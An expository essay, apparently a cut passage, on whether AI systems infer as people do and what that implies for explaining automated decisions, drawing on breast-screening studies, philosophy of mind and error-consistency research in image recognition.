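# Whether machines reason as people do, and what that means for the need to explain their decisions

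## What it means for a machine to infer, and why similarity matters

To infer is to draw a conclusion from information. A radiologist does this when she looks at a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and decides that the woman should come back for further tests. An image classifier, a computer program that sorts pictures into categories, can produce the same result from the same image. If neither gives reasons, patients may still accept the radiologist's conclusion more readily, possibly because they assume she thinks roughly as they do. Psychology and computer science, as much as philosophy and law, bear on whether people can assume the same of artificial intelligence (AI) and, if not, whether automated decisions need explicit reasons.

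The example is close to current practice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review from December 2025, lists AI-assisted screening in Denmark, Sweden and Germany, with 463,094 women in the German study alone. In Britain, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 50,000 women to test a Google tool in place of the second of two human readers. Pairs of human readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration. In 93 cases they overruled the tool when it had rightly flagged a woman whose cancer was found at the time or within about three years. Warren and colleagues, some of whom work for Google, think that better explainability could help. That may be right, but missing reasons cannot explain all of these rejections. Of the 84 cases where the true site of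 the cancer was on record, the tool had marked the wrong place in 36, so readers who looked there and saw nothing had good reason to reject its finding. Arbitration also removed a great many of the tool's false alarms.

People may also prefer a human verdict for reasons that may be unrelated to how people or machines think. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes "algorithm aversion", a tendency to resist relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform people. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations* (2021) adds that people mostly prefer a human they regard as an expert, even one who makes worse decisions. Another possible reason is responsibility. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said that patients want to know that a clinician, not a computer, is accountable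 for the outcome. A patient who cares about that would still care even if someone proved that the program reasons exactly as a doctor does.

### Inference in people and in machines

Logicians usually sort inferences into three kinds. In deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion. Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule, and abduction goes from the evidence to the explanation that fits it best. Engineers use "inference" more narrowly, to mean running a trained model on new input. Every spam filter infers in this sense, whether or not it resembles a mind. In the broad sense, inference means going from information to a conclusion. That definition doesn't specify the process in between, which is where a person and a machine might or might not be alike.

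Most of the systems at issue are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and transforms them, and the last layer produces the final output, such as a probability of cancer. A training program sets the weights by feeding in examples with known answers, measuring how far off the output is, and shifting each weight slightly to reduce the error, many times over. No programmer writes down the resulting rule, which may involve millions or billions of weights. This is the main source of a network's opacity, meaning that an observer cannot follow its decision process. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it produces text by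 making such predictions one after another.

### Explanation, justification and transparency

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to a woman who runs a bakery. An *explanation* is an account of what produced the decision. For example, the bank might tell her that two missed card payments last year pulled her score below the threshold, and that she would have passed without them. A *justification* gives reasons to accept the decision, whether or not those reasons produced it. The bank might tell her that borrowers with her level of debt often default, and that the loan would have put her shop at risk. *Transparency* is how far outsiders can inspect the process. The bank could provide it by publishing the program's code, weights and error rates, and the data behind it.

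Justifying a decision, explaining it and disclosing how the program works are different things. Suppose a bank's program refuses an applicant and the bank cites her debt, but her postcode actually decided the outcome. The statement about her debt may still be true, and may even be a good reason to refuse her, but it doesn't explain the decision. An honest explanation would show that the program didn't act on any acceptable justification. The bank could also publish every weight in the network without helping her understand her own case.

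### The argument from similarity

The argument starts from the premise that someone who has to live with a decision needs the reasons for it, so that she can judge whether to accept or contest it. If the decider reasons as she does, she can work out the reasons herself by considering the facts the decider had and asking what would have led her to the same conclusion. This is projection, which means predicting another agent by assuming that it thinks as one does. If the decider reasons differently, projection gives her the wrong reasons, and somebody has to tell her the right ones. On this argument, the more closely machines reason like people, the weaker the case for explicit reasons becomes.

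*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) recounts a case that gives the worry some support. A skin cancer classifier approved in Europe as a medical device performed at the level of dermatologists. But in training it had learned to associate melanoma with surgical skin markings, the ink that doctors put on suspicious spots, and its false positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test. A patient guessing at the classifier's reasons would most likely have thought of the mole's colour or ragged edge rather than the ink.

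The evidence that people need reasons for AI decisions is mixed. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the question, 70.2% preferred an AI system with high accuracy and a comprehensible decision path to one with higher accuracy and no such path. Yet *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a British citizens' jury study in which 86–92% chose accuracy over explainability in health care, though the preference was reversed in criminal justice. The wording may account for part of the gap, since patients in the hospital survey were not told how much accuracy they would be giving up. The survey also covered only AI, so it cannot show whether the same patients would demand a comprehensible path from a physician. Whether asking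 more of the machine is a double standard is a separate dispute.

The phrase "as she does" is also a problem, because radiologists do not always have reasons they could state. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that radiologists detect an abnormality at better than chance after a momentary glimpse of a mammogram. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people scored no better than chance, even with unlimited time. So a patient is wrong if she believes she could reconstruct such a judgement by putting herself in the radiologist's place. Another radiologist might not manage it either. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, thirty-nine radiologists gave their impressions after half a second, on two occasions. Agreement between radiologists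 was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and no radiologist's agreement with his or her own earlier impressions reached 0.75, the usual mark of good reliability.

Nobody in a clinic reads a mammogram in half a second. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* describes BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary radiologists share for masses, asymmetries, calcifications and other findings. A colleague who knows it can often work out why a reader called a woman back. So the patient probably has something weaker than the argument needs, namely confidence that someone who resembles the radiologist in the relevant way could supply the reasons. She may have no good grounds for that confidence. Bonezzi and colleagues tested in experiments whether people only believe that they understand human decision-makers better than algorithms.

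### Answers, errors, concepts and steps

The claim that a machine reasons as people do can mean one or more of four things, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the others.

The easiest similarity to check is whether machines and people give the same answers. *Robust performance of deep learning for distinguishing glioblastoma from single brain metastasis* measured agreement among four classifiers and two human readers of brain scans using kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The classifiers agreed with one another at 0.61 to 0.74, the two humans with each other at 0.51, and classifiers with humans at only 0.17 to 0.55. The classifiers seem to resemble one another more than they resemble people, but there were only two human readers, and the classifiers all worked from measurements that software had computed from the scans, which by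 itself would push them towards agreement.

Comparing a person's errors with a machine's is more informative than comparing their scores. Suppose a radiologist and a classifier each read 90 of the same 100 mammograms correctly. They may fail on the same ten, or they may have no errors in common and disagree on twenty. Their accuracy is identical in both cases, but only the first suggests that the same things mislead them. This matters to a hospital because a second reader who fails exactly where the first does is of no use as a check.

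Two deciders may also agree on every case and still differ in their *concepts*, the features and categories they use to represent the material. To test this, Makino and colleagues gave 720 breast examinations to ten radiologists and five networks, blurring the images to varying degrees to remove fine detail. For soft tissue lesions, the blurring made almost no difference to the radiologists, while the networks became less confident and separated malignant from harmless cases less well. The networks had therefore been using fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the regions that radiologists had marked as suspicious. For microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium, blurring impaired both groups, so the test did not reveal a difference between radiologists and networks there. But networks trained on blurred images coped about as well with soft tissue lesions as networks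 trained on sharp ones. This means the networks did not need the fine detail, and their difference from radiologists seems to have come at least partly from the training images rather than from anything fixed in the nature of networks. The sample was also small, with about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

Finally, there are the *steps*, the operations that lead from the image to the verdict, and their order. Even the steps that people take are not settled. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, describe two accounts of what an expert does in the first second. In one, a first glance gives an overall impression that guides the eye to the suspicious region. In the other, the glance signals only that something is wrong, and the expert then searches more thoroughly. Earlier experiments favoured the second account, because radiologists who detected an abnormality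 within half a second could locate it no better than chance. Carrigan and colleagues object that these experiments counted a click just outside the lesion as a miss and made too little allowance for lucky guesses. In their own data, many apparently wrong clicks carried rough information about the location.

The argument from similarity requires machines and people to reason with similar concepts and steps, because reasons consist of these. Similar answers are not enough, because the skin cancer classifier matched the dermatologists and yet anyone who tried to guess its reasons would have failed. Someone who only wants to know when a machine will fail needs less similarity, since if its errors closely matched people's, she could use her own sense of which cases are hard.

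### An early proposal to find out by experiment

Pedersen and Johansen, a psychologist and a computer scientist in Norway, addressed the question before most of this evidence existed. Their paper *Behavioural artificial intelligence* (2020), which circulated as a manuscript in 2019, begins by claiming that AI learns and draws conclusions "similarly to what humans do", only faster and on more material. They reason that brain research inspired neural networks, that both brains and networks learn from experience and feedback, and that both are opaque, since people also have difficulty explaining how they reached a judgement. By the conclusion, they call humans and machines "fundamentally different entities" that both make judgements with consequences for people. Their case for resemblance is weak. Engineers can borrow an idea from the brain without building something that works like one, and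 Pedersen and Johansen themselves point out that a network needs masses of data where a person may learn from a single instance.

Pedersen and Johansen's proposal is stronger than their claims. They want to study machines as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied human judgement in the 1970s, without looking inside anyone's head. Tversky and Kahneman found, for example, that people may judge words that begin with R to be more common than words with R in third place, because the former come to mind more easily. They inferred a mental shortcut from the pattern of mistakes. To do the same with machines, an experimenter would assemble a group of AI systems as participants, either rival systems for one task or versions of a single system trained on different data sets. She would assign them at random to two conditions that differ in one respect, measure the average effect on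 their judgements, and only then look for differences between individual systems. Pedersen and Johansen expect this to yield "another type of transparency" even where the systems' inner workings remain inaccessible.

It would be a limited sort of transparency. The paper itself notes, in another context, that knowing 60 percent of girls prefer one flavour of ice cream does not tell you which to serve to a colleague's daughter. In the same way, an experiment on a group of lending programs could establish that they tend to mark down certain postcodes, and the baker would still not know why the bank refused her. The paper also never defines "similarly". Its experiments would reveal tendencies in answers and errors, while much of its case for resemblance concerns how networks represent and process their inputs. It offers no rule for deciding when two systems that behave alike also infer alike.

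## When two reasoners can be said to infer alike

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several candidates for the rule that Pedersen and Johansen lacked. They disagree mainly about whether behaviour alone can show that two reasoners infer alike, or whether someone has to examine their internal processes.

### Two adding machines

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in *Vision* (1982) that a full account of any information-processing system covers three levels. The top level is the problem the system solves. The middle level is the procedure it uses and how it represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the physical material that carries out the procedure.

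Suppose two adding machines both print 85 when someone enters 47 and 38. One adds in columns, as children learn to at school. It adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 4, 3 and 1. The other starts at 47 and counts up by one, 38 times. As long as neither breaks, they give the same answer to every sum, so comparing their answers can't reveal that they follow different procedures. An engineer could build either machine from brass gears or from transistors, so machines made of different materials can still follow the same procedure.

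An outsider can still tell the machines apart without opening them. The counting machine takes ten times as long to add 380 as to add 38, while the column machine has only one more column to add. Their errors also differ. If the column machine fails to carry, it prints 75, and if the counting machine misses a step, it prints 84. Psychologists studying people similarly rely on response times and mistakes, because correct answers are weak evidence of the procedure used.

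In Marr's terms, the argument from similarity concerns the middle level, where concepts and steps belong. It makes no difference to a patient whether neurons or silicon carry out the reasoning. Matching response times and errors would be evidence of a shared procedure, and matching internal states would be better evidence. But whether two procedures count as the same depends on how finely one describes them. Suppose one person adds columns from the right, and another starts from the left and corrects afterwards. Both are doing column addition under a coarse description, but a fine enough description would distinguish any two people. Marr's levels include no rule for choosing how fine the description should be, so the choice has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. For the patient, the comparison should probably be between reasons, meaning whether the same facts count towards the same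 conclusion with roughly the same weight.

### Block's machine and Dennett's stance

Response times and errors are also behaviour, so perhaps enough behavioural evidence would always show whether two reasoners infer alike. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) challenges this idea with a thought experiment. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every one in which one party's contributions are sensible. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each reply, the machine does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. It would respond sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator typed, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster"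 because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

He supports this with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until somebody notices that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are as good as before, but they are no longer evidence that he is good at chess.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine, since by Block's rough figure it would need to store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so a merely possible counterexample is enough. This seems right, but behaviour still has some value as evidence, because a real machine that could talk sensibly about anything for an hour could not be doing it by lookup alone. Lookup is a more serious worry in narrow tests, where a system might have stored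 the answers. Success on new questions, whose answers nobody could have stored, is therefore better evidence than success on familiar ones.

A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the argument itself. It argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, a broad enough view of its behaviour would show that the machine lacks intelligence. Block had already conceded that a list compiled last year contains nothing about this week's news, but he thought that a castaway who had missed the news could still be intelligent. In another essay, Block raises a further problem for anyone who relies on behaviour alone, which is that ordinary descriptions of behaviour already assume something about its cause. For example, the same arm movements may be a throw or a dance to get the ants off, depending on what causes them.

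Block still allows that a machine could think without working as people do. He imagines Martians who behave just like us, writing for our journals and enjoying our films. Psychologists then discover that their minds work differently. One species might apply rules of inference directly to English sentences, for example, while the other first translates them into a language that makes their logical form explicit. Block says it would be chauvinism to call the Martians unintelligent. So a network may still be reasoning even if its procedure differs from ours. A human would predict a Martian's conclusions correctly, and she might also be right about which facts influenced it, even though it applied different rules to them.

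In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes a method people constantly use to predict behavior. They treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if its beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess program assumes that it "wants" to win and has "noticed" the threat to its queen, and so expects the queen to move. The alternatives are the *physical stance*, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which predicts from what the parts are for. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it will do over a wide range of situations, and that there is no further inner fact it could be missing. Other writers use the stance to set a standard for explaining machine decisions.

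The evidence that a system has beliefs in this sense is that attributing them to it successfully predicts what it does in new situations, where the other stances would do worse or take far more work. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees adds nothing to knowing what it is for. Someone who assumed that the skin cancer classifier wanted to find melanoma and weighed up moles as a dermatologist does might have predicted its outputs well for a while. But her predictions would have failed on moles marked with surgical ink, and to explain the failures she would have had to look at how engineers had trained the classifier.

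Block's machine is awkward for Dennett because one could predict its behavior very well by treating it as Aunt Bertha. Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in 1978, proposing the amendment that sensible responses show intelligence only if the system produces them without a search that grows exponentially with each step. Block answered that this places a condition on the inner process, which was what he had been arguing for. It is hard to see how Dennett could avoid that conclusion. Stephen Stich, another philosopher, objected that people often believe irrational things, and that a method that assumes rationality has little to offer when they do.

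The adding machines present a simpler problem for the argument from similarity. Anyone who assumes that each machine is trying to get the sum right will predict both machines' answers perfectly. Dennett could reply that their procedures are a matter for the design stance and have nothing to do with what they believe. But even then, predictive success cannot show that two reasoners take similar steps. It may still be enough for a user who only wants to know what a system will do next.

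### Performance and competence

Whether two reasoners behave alike can be a misleading guide to whether they infer alike. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect things to fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

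Firestone, a psychologist, wants researchers to allow for such limitations in machines before concluding that machines think differently. He suggests three ways of doing so, each with an example from image recognition:

- *Limit the machine as people are limited.* Tiny alterations to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a dog, and critics have taken people's immunity as a sign of a deep difference. But human eyes may simply not register the alterations. When researchers placed a model of the retina in front of several networks, the alterations needed to fool them looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly called it a dog.
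- *Limit people as the machine is limited.* Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list of labels. Firestone and a colleague gave people a similar restricted choice, and they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- *Fit the task to each.* People's recognition of a cropped image collapses abruptly once the visible patch gets too small, while that of networks had seemed to fade gradually. The experimenters had chosen the patches by testing people. With patches chosen by testing networks, the networks showed an abrupt drop as well.

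On this criterion, two reasoners show evidence of a shared competence if a difference between them disappears once researchers remove the limitation they suspect of causing it. A difference that survives is more likely to be deep. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky to sign, but he still failed to acquire the grammar. For machines, Firestone cites an experiment in which nine image networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a trivial task for people. He finds no superficial limitation that would explain the failure. Those networks are now old, so the result illustrates the method better than it describes current systems. The mammogram experiment by Makino and colleagues suggests a shallower difference, since networks trained on blurred images managed without the fine detail that other networks had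 relied on.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction between competence and performance to language models, where it is harder to apply. Language models often do better on reasoning problems when they can write out intermediate steps. This could equally mean that demanding an immediate answer had masked their competence, or that the written steps are part of the reasoning and the models lack the competence without them.

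The criterion has a general weakness, which is that a determined defender of machines can blame any failure on performance. Requiring an experiment to support each such excuse only partly solves the problem. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that researchers may also disagree about what the competence is, and so mistake a difference in interests for a disagreement about facts. With the adding machines, the competence might be getting sums right or adding by columns, and no experiment can decide which of these a researcher should care about.

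### The human side of the comparison

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) mainly objects that critics compare machines with an idealized picture of people. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation": defining a mental ability by its human form and then exaggerating how well humans exercise it. He doesn't propose a new test. Much psychological research contradicts the flattering picture of people as dispassionate reasoners who know their own motives. Research on animals suffered from the same bias. Experimenters tested children in the lap of someone they knew and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, but overlooked how much the conditions differed.

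Buckner responds to four common criticisms of deep (many-layered) neural networks: that they need too much data, are easily fooled by odd images, cannot be interpreted, and exploit loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The difference in data can look overwhelming. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner answers that human learning draws on more examples than common sense supposes. He also holds that human decisions are opaque and that people are notorious for exploiting loopholes themselves. Some critics even deny that networks "really" learn, because they cannot formally demonstrate what they have learned, but Buckner observes that by this standard children do not really learn to walk either.

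Buckner's standard requires data from actual people who did the same task under comparable conditions, including their failures. The radiologists whose half-second impressions varied from one occasion to the next are a better comparison than an imagined radiologist who can justify every verdict. Buckner also insists that the relevant kind of similarity depends on the purpose. Someone modelling the brain needs a different kind of similarity than someone deciding whether a machine can take over a job.

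But a shared defect is weak evidence of shared reasoning. A network and a doctor may both be opaque while relying on different features of a scan. Buckner accepts that rebutting the criticisms does not establish a deep similarity. His point also raises a problem for the argument from similarity as applied to people. If people know less about their own reasoning than they suppose, a patient who assumes that a radiologist reasons as she does may also be wrong.

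### Looking inside

The remaining approach is to examine a system's internal workings. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers remarks that attempts to infer mental states from behaviour alone, including Dennett's, have gradually fallen out of favour. He wants researchers to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or being 80% sure, each directed at a proposition such as "it is raining". Finding which concepts a system represents is not enough. Suppose researchers discover that a lending program has active representations of a demographic group and of refused loans. The program might represent that banks often refuse this group, or its goal might be to refuse them. The concepts are the same in both cases, but the difference would matter greatly to an applicant.

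Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, in which one system reads another's internal states and writes a running record of its attitudes. For a chess program, the record might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. An extended version, *reason logging*, would link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it. Researchers could then check whether a network reached its conclusion from the considerations that would have persuaded a person. This check is close to what the argument from similarity requires, and much closer than checking whether the network and the person give the same answers.

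Chalmers looks for two kinds of evidence that an internal state represents something. The state should carry *information*, for example by becoming active when the input contains a cat. It should also have a *use*, for example by making the network produce text about cats when researchers strengthen it. Theories of mental content increasingly appeal to both. Information accounts well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use accounts better for abstract ideas but often leaves the content indeterminate. In one experiment he discusses, researchers located a language model's apparent belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and edited it to say Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when researchers gave it the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply the Eiffel Tower, as a person who had changed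 her mind presumably would.

Most current methods look only for propositions that researchers thought of beforehand, and they are better at finding something like beliefs than something like goals. Some philosophers also deny that AI systems have beliefs at all. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining "generalized" attitudes that require no mind, so that even a thermostat has a goal. But a match then means less, since a person and a thermostat can share a goal. He also allows that some contents may be impossible to express in human language. Radiologists may have no name, for example, for the fine detail that the mammogram networks used. A log written in English could therefore make a network look more human than it is.

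Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a broader case for studying mechanisms. They want to explain how the whole trained system works, whereas existing tools usually explain one decision at a time, by identifying the features that influenced it or the change that would have reversed it. They recommend that researchers study the system as biologists study an organism, by breaking an ability down into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform them, interfering with those parts to test the idea, and working out how they act together. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Identifying the label as the influential feature does not explain why the word outweighed the fruit. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond to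 both images and text, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

By this standard, two reasoners infer alike if their working parts play the same roles and fit together in the same way. Research on circuits has begun to describe these roles and connections in parts of some networks, though Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the work is slow and laborious. The standard may also be too strict, because Block's Martians would fail it even though they reach every conclusion that people reach. Applying it also requires a comparable account of the human. Researchers can inspect nearly every computation in a network, but as Chalmers notes, nobody knows a person's brain in anything like that detail, so for now they can compare the network's mechanisms only with a rough account of the radiologist's.

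## Image recognition: whether machines and people make the same mistakes

Researchers have compared the mistakes of people and machines most closely in image recognition, because both can label exactly the same pictures. Neural networks matched people's accuracy on ordinary photographs years ago, but this is weak evidence that the two work alike, since different procedures can earn the same score. Both also make few mistakes on such photographs, which leaves little to compare. Researchers therefore use harder pictures, such as line drawings or distorted photographs, and record which ones people and networks each get wrong.

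### Measuring shared mistakes

Accurate deciders agree often by chance. Suppose a radiologist and a classifier are each right about 90% of mammograms, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results will match in 82%. For two deciders with accuracies p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>:

expected agreement = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)

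Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed comparing people and networks by their *error consistency*, which is how far two deciders err on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They measure it with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the two deciders err on exactly the same cases, 0 if their mistakes overlap only as much as expected by chance, and negative if they overlap less than that. If the radiologist and the classifier match on 84 of 100 mammograms, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Kappa is low despite the 84% agreement because each makes ten mistakes and they share only two, one more than expected by chance.

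Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to interpret kappa. If the classifier copies the radiologist's result on some fraction of cases, and on the rest is right as often as she is but independently of her, kappa equals the fraction copied. A kappa of 0.11 is what one would expect if the classifier copied about one case in nine.

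Error consistency records only whether each answer was right. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, they count as agreeing, although their mistakes have little in common. Kappa also depends on how accurate the two deciders are. If one is always right, kappa is 0 (or undefined, if both are), however similar they are, and a large difference in accuracy keeps it low.

### Texture and shape

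The best-known evidence that networks and people recognise objects differently comes from pictures in which an object's outline suggests one answer and its surface another. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such pictures, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. Participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise that limited further processing in the brain, and then picked one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), whose early units respond to small patches of the image, labelled the same pictures. All four had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

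When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because both people and networks found many of the pictures hard to recognise.

The difference seems to come largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object, and trained the ResNet-50 design on the result. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%. Ordinary training may have favoured texture because a network can do fairly well on ordinary photographs without using an object's overall form. In another of their tests, a network that could use only patches of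 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

Later work has cast doubt on how much the test proves. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that people agree much less about the textures in these pictures (kappa 0.29) than about the shapes (0.73). People may therefore have sometimes chosen the shape only because they could not make out the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background of the pictures raised a network's shape score without any change to the network. This raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on repainted pictures did. So the repainted pictures may have taught ResNet-50 to disregard texture without teaching it to perceive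 shape as people do. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), which tests networks by selectively suppressing features, rejects the original claim in its title.

The experiment still illustrates how projection can fail, as it did with the skin cancer classifier. Someone who saw a network correctly label ordinary photographs of cats would probably assume that it responded to the ears, legs and outline.

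### Whether the same pictures cause trouble

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to the same pictures, along with line drawings, silhouettes and ordinary photographs. They compared people with sixteen standard CNNs and with CORnet-S, a network whose designers had modelled it on the primate visual system and whose connections loop back as the brain's do. For the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, average kappas included the following:

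| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| A person and AlexNet (2012) | 0.080 |
| A person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| A person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

The brain-inspired network made almost the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its mistakes were no more like people's. Networks that scored better on ImageNet did not make more human-like mistakes on these pictures or on line drawings, though they did on silhouettes. CNNs also agreed with one another more than people did, even when their designs differed considerably. A hospital that uses one network to check another may therefore get less protection than it expects.

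Two people's mistakes overlap well beyond chance, but their figure of 0.331 is still closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Someone who used her own mistakes to predict another person's would often be wrong, though she would do better than if she were predicting ResNet-50's. People also saw the pictures only briefly, so they might make different mistakes with more time to look.

Differences in accuracy somewhat exaggerate the contrast between human–human and human–machine agreement. On silhouettes, people were right 75% of the time on average and the CNNs 54%. If a person and a CNN have those accuracies, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 21% of pictures, so their kappa cannot exceed about 0.56. Two equally accurate people could in principle reach 1. This limit is too high to explain kappas near zero, but it means the two sets of figures are not quite comparable.

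### Whether the gap has narrowed

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs degraded by noise or blur. Earlier networks had handled such distortions much worse than people did. The best of the newer ones were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people saw each picture only briefly. Larger training sets improved accuracy more than new designs did. Most networks still got the same pictures wrong as one another, while people got different ones wrong. Training on ten to a thousand times as many pictures often brought networks' mistakes closer to people's, but a substantial gap remained.

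The 2021 results also show the risk of relying on a single measure of similarity. Some of the networks had been trained on pictures altered to cause errors, a method called adversarial training. The more of this training they had, the more they relied on shape rather than texture, as people do. But they also became worse at recognising pictures degraded in ordinary ways, and rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

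Those comparisons gave kappa as a single number with no margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated one for the 2021 data by bootstrapping. They repeatedly drew new samples from the recorded answers, with repeats allowed, and recalculated kappa each time. If kappa varies widely between samples, it depends heavily on which pictures were in the test. In simulations, even 400 pictures left an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference the 2021 study found between people and machines. Averaging over all 17 sets makes the overall figures steadier, and the main finding, that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people, still held.

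No network's range was clearly separate from those of its neighbours in the ranking. In Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been second on this measure. So a claim that a new network errs more like people than the last one should carry little weight unless it comes with a margin of error. Klein and colleagues recommend testing each person or network on at least 1,000 pictures, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and never above 90%.

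*LAION-C* (2025) reports a more recent test, which used distorted pictures meant to challenge networks trained on vast collections of web images. Kappas between people and networks ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, and the paper calls the differences "still quite large". These kappas are well above the figures of about 0.07 from 2020, but the pictures were different, so the increase may not reflect any change in the networks. Only one person answered for each picture, so there is no way to calculate how consistent people were with one another, and a kappa of 0.45 could be close to the level between two people or far below it.

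Networks have moved further towards people in their preference for shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images modelled on what a developing child sees. One version came close to the human preference for shape, and the approach surpassed every other network in the comparison, including vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. This suggests that by mid-2025 changing the training material had nearly removed the difference between networks and people, which adding more material had not done. Given the doubts about the test, it is too early to conclude that these networks perceive shape as children do.

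Networks have caught up with people in accuracy on many difficult pictures, and some have come close to people's preference for shape. The evidence that they now make the same mistakes is much weaker, and the kappa figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they may not hold for the strongest vision-language models of 2026. Klein and colleagues also point out that a network that becomes more accurate than people may score as less similar to them just because it makes fewer mistakes.

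### Images designed to fool a network

An *adversarial image* is an image designed to make a network give a wrong label. Firestone's examples, the slightly altered cat and the meaningless patterns that networks label with confidence, are both adversarial. To alter a photograph, an attacker calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the network's output, then shifts the pixels in the direction that favours the wrong label, often too slightly for a person to notice.

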